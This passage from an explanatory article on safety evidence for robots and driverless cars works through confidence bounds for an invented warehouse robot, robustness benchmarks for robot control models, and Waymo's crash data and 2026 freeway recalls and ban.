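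Their experiments also show that performance in familiar conditions can be a poor guide to performance in unfamiliar ones. Control models trained on 4, 8 and 16 of 64 possible tasks had almost the same average prediction error on their training tasks, between 0.0065 and 0.0067. On tasks outside their training set, they succeeded in 0.8%, 23.9% and 82.3% of trials, respectively.

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, give a finer bound for models that sort inputs into two classes:

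error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + relevant difference + best joint error

The relevant difference includes only changes that affect how often two models of the same type would disagree, so a new wall colour need not loosen the bound if it never affects a model's answer. Engineers can estimate this difference from unlabelled inputs, such as camera images from the new warehouse. The best joint error is the lowest total error that any single model of that type could achieve across both domains. Measuring it requires labelled results from the new domain, which the team hoped to do without.

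### When a few orders fall outside the domain

Untested conditions can also turn up in the warehouse where the team ran its tests. Suppose 1% of the invented robot's orders fall outside the validated domain and its checks miss them. Since the team has no evidence about these orders, it has to allow for all of them ending unsafely:

upper bound = 0.99 × 0.37% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.37%

More trials inside the domain would barely lower the bound. With 8,000 flawless orders instead of 800, it would fall only to 1.04%. Reducing the share of missed departures from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to 0.47%.

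The team also has to estimate that share. The team can't do this from the robot's own records, which contain only the departures it detected, but people could inspect a random sample of accepted orders. If they checked 368 and found none outside the domain, the share would be below 1% with 97.5% confidence. The bound inside the domain is 0.46% at the same confidence, so the total is about 1.46%, and both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. The inspectors could still overlook a condition that nobody had put on the list.

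Assuming that every missed departure ends unsafely is pessimistic. If only one in ten did, the total would be 0.47%. But the one-in-ten figure would need its own evidence, for example from independent force limits that the team had also tested outside the domain.

### New hardware, same task

A change to the robot can affect every order, even if the warehouse stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that the same command can have different physical consequences depending on the current state, and that evidence for one body or configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change.

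Braking is a simple example. If the brakes are already working at their limit, then:

braking distance = mass × speed² ÷ (2 × braking force)

Suppose the invented order picker has a mass of 100 kg, drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes with a force of 225 newtons. It stops in 0.5 m, or 0.7 m with a battery that is 40 kg heavier. If its person detector triggers the brakes when a person is 0.6 m away, the robot stops in time with the old battery but hits the person with the new one, even though the detector works as it did before.

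A heavier payload also makes contact with the arm more dangerous. If the load rises from 2 kg to 5 kg, the arm's effective mass rises from 8 kg to 11 kg. The speed limit for moving towards someone's chest then falls from 0.69 to 0.60 m/s under the contact formula for robots that work near people.

A new gripper can change how the robot recovers from a fault. The hypothetical team chose fingers that stay closed without power. If it replaced them with a suction cup, a power cut could stop the pump and release the jar. The control model might still recognise every jar and choose the right box, but the old fault tests would no longer show what happens to the jar in a power cut.

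### Measured drops in performance

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) compares the effect of drawing a new sample with that of changing the conditions. π0.5, a general-purpose control model, succeeded in 97.6% of 2,000 simulated trials and 97.4% of 10,000 new ones. In CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot carries out five tasks in a row, a model called X-VLA completed 709 of 1,000 sequences with the original starting poses but only 459 after the researchers resampled them. The 95% interval for the drop is 21 to 29 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

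A confidence bound can therefore be correct for the original conditions and far too low for others. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a control model called ABot-M0, which failed in 65 of 2,000 standard trials. That gives an upper bound of about 4% on its failure rate. With no further training, the same model failed in 20% of the 10,030 variants in *LIBERO-Plus*. The failure rate was 34% with a different camera view and 39% with a different starting pose of the arm.

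Models have become much more robust since the first tests on these variants. In 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* reported an average success rate of 15.6% for OpenVLA and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version. The table compares ABot-M0 with two other models from late 2026, described in *ΔWAM* (2026) and *EffectWAM* (2026). The last column is the failure rate on the variants divided by the failure rate on the original tasks, calculated from the published rates.

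| Source of the results | Success on original tasks | Success on all variants | With a different camera view | With a different starting pose | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboSeed* (ABot-M0) | 96.8% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 6.1 times |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 6.8 times |
| *EffectWAM* | 99.2% | 93.1% | Over 91% | Over 91% | 8.6 times |

The third model loses the fewest percentage points, but its failures increase by the largest factor. That factor matters more for a claim that failures are rare. A team that expected fewer than 1% of orders to fail would see nearly 7% fail.

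These models have different weak points too. The ΔWAM model handles new starting poses almost as well as the original ones but fails in nearly two out of five trials with a different camera view. NEO-VLA, the model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), succeeds in 94.5% of trials under camera changes but does worse when the robot's starting pose or the layout changes. *From Pixels to Actions* warns that simulator versions, camera set-ups and training data differ between studies, so small differences between models mean little.

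The *LIBERO-PRO* benchmark moves objects, alters the surrounding scene, or changes details such as an object's colour and size, without changing the meaning of the task. According to *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), these changes often cause failures in models that do well on the original tasks.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 control policies on eight held-out tasks, with 22 changes made before a trial and 20 made while it is running. The changes made during a trial reduced the success rate of LingBot-VA from 98.5% to 81.8%. They reduced that of Anchor-Align, which its developers had designed for robustness, from 91.3% to 61.6%.

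Long tasks make such comparisons harder because some episodes start out harder than others. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) therefore pairs each changed episode of a household task with an unchanged one that has the same starting conditions. It varies one factor at a time, at several fixed strengths. The hypothetical team could do the same with the order picker by running each order once with the usual lamp and once with a dimmer one.

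All these benchmarks use conditions chosen to challenge the robot, so the drops do not predict how it would perform in a particular warehouse. They do show that a high success rate cannot be assumed to carry over just because nobody has shown that it doesn't.

### A new city and a new type of road

Driverless taxis provide evidence from real use. The insurance institute's study by Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer reportable crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. Most of the roughly 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 were in Phoenix, and only about 1% were in Austin.

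| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Reportable crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.555 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

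At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have resulted in about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the uneven mix of cities does not explain the overall result.

The Austin result is much less informative because it rests on only two crashes. The difference is 3.6%, which is why the paper gives it as 3% and IIHS's news release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives it as 4%. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high. If Waymo's cars were 68% safer in Austin too, they would have had a 13% chance of at least two crashes over the distance they drove there. The data therefore show neither that the cars drove worse in Austin nor that their advantage in other cities carried over. Teoh and colleagues say that their results may not apply to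 Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

The study also excluded freeways, because Waymo's cars did not drive on them without a human during those years. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes occurred on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, and none on roads with a limit above 45 mph. When Waymo later took its driverless cars onto freeways, they encountered lane closures in fast traffic, a situation the crash study had no evidence about.

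NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, states that six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events, recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human, and updated their software. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June.

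On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones.

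Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued service on ordinary streets. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will let them return to freeways. The DMV gave no date for a decision.

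A good crash record on city streets could not show that Waymo's cars were safe on freeways, although Waymo had designed them to drive there. Even a crash count that included freeways would have missed the Route 101 encounters, because none of them ended in a crash. Anyone relying on crash counts also needs to record dangerous events that end without harm.

### When some transfer is justified

If no evidence carried over to new conditions, testing would be useless, because no future order will be exactly like a tested one. Training on varied data can teach a robot to ignore differences that don't matter. The arm in the study by Wang and colleagues did almost as well on new combinations as models trained on every combination. The models of 2025 could not have reached EffectWAM's 93.1%. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies of the same company's cars found crash rates 64% and 55% below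 those of human drivers. They conclude that the company has maintained its level of safety while its technology and operating area changed.

These examples justify expecting some transfer, but they do not show how much. Waymo's advantage appeared in all three cities with enough data for a useful comparison, but the reduction in San Francisco was less than half that in Phoenix. A team therefore needs bridging evidence, which connects the old results to the new conditions. The team has to identify which situations at the new site the old trials covered, explain why those situations should be equally dangerous there, and test the rest.

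Suppose 90% of orders at a second invented warehouse match those at the first, in the same proportions, and the other 10% are for bags of flour, which the robot has never handled. Without new trials, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe outcomes would be 0.9 × 0.37% + 10%, or about 10.3%. If the team ran 300 flour orders there with no unsafe outcome, the bound would fall to about 0.54%. This figure uses a 97.5% confidence bound for each part, which gives 95% confidence in the total.

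If the team ignored the old evidence and sampled from all orders at the second warehouse, it would need about 560 flawless trials to reach the same bound. The old results therefore save a little under half the work, but only if the matching orders are equally dangerous at both sites. To check this, the team should also run some of those orders at the new site. Fifty-nine trials without an unsafe outcome would rule out a rate above 5%, which is enough to reveal a serious problem with the floor or the lighting but not a small increase in risk.

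Dividing the orders this way doesn't work for a new body or gripper, because that change affects every order. The team could instead reuse results for parts the change doesn't affect, such as the person detector, and measure the new forces, stopping distances and responses to faults. To reuse results for single skills, the team would also need to check the states in which each skill now starts.

Regulations that California approved in April 2026 require companies to test autonomous vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy them. Each stage requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

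Even 50,000 miles without a crash support only an upper bound of about 60 crashes per million miles, nearly 15 times the human rate in the insurance institute's study. Testing this short can reveal frequent problems, but it cannot show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver.

### Which updates void which evidence

Conditions also change at a site where the robot has worked for years. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes in hardware, software, calibration, tools, communication, human behaviour and task scope among those that can alter capability and risk. Repeating every test after each small change would be impractical, so the team has to use its assurance case to work out which claims depend on what has changed. For the invented order picker, the result might look like this.

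| Change (invented example) | Evidence the team must renew | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Softer finger pads | Grasping, carrying and placing trials, slip tests | Driving, person detection, emergency stop |
| Heavier battery | Stopping distances, collision forces, battery reserve for fallback | Recognition of goods, grip strength |
| Retrained grasping model | Grasping trials, hand-offs to later skills, alarm thresholds | Independent speed and force limits |
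| Camera in a new position | Every skill that uses the camera, including verification | Brakes, motor tests |
| Staff begin to work closer to the robot | Exposure figures, risk estimate, trials with people nearby | Component failure data |

The last change would not appear in any software log, so the team needs to monitor the site as well as the robot. The entries in the right-hand column also depend on the parts being separate. If the grasping model and the person detector share a neural network, retraining one may change the other, so the team has to test both.

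Frequent updates also raise the chance of accepting an unreliable model. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the grasping model every month and accepts each version after 299 orders without a failure. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing this test. If all 12 versions in a year were that unreliable, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46%. To keep that chance at 5%, the manufacturer would need to test each version on 546 orders without a failure.

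A retest after a failure needs new cases as well as a replay of the failure. Suppose a company recreates the 13 construction-zone entries from Waymo's filing in a simulator, and its new software avoids all of them. Even if the 13 were a random sample of difficult zones, the software could still fail in up to 21% of such zones. But they happened on only three days, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. Counting each day as one case raises the upper bound to 63%. The company therefore also needs to test the software in construction zones that its engineers did not use while fixing it.

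While the evidence is incomplete, the operator can narrow the claim instead of withdrawing it entirely. According to a letter from NHTSA about a separate recall over flooded lanes, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing a permanent remedy. The freeway order was also a restriction, since the cars could still operate on city streets.

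A restriction works only if the team knows which conditions cause the problem and the robot can reliably avoid them. If the invented order picker drops jars only from the top shelf, its operator can close that shelf to jar orders and keep the robot on its other work. If jars also fall from lower shelves and nobody knows why, the operator should stop all jar orders. If the same gripper then begins to drop tins and cartons, the operator has to withdraw the claim for the whole robot until the team finds and fixes the cause and runs new trials.
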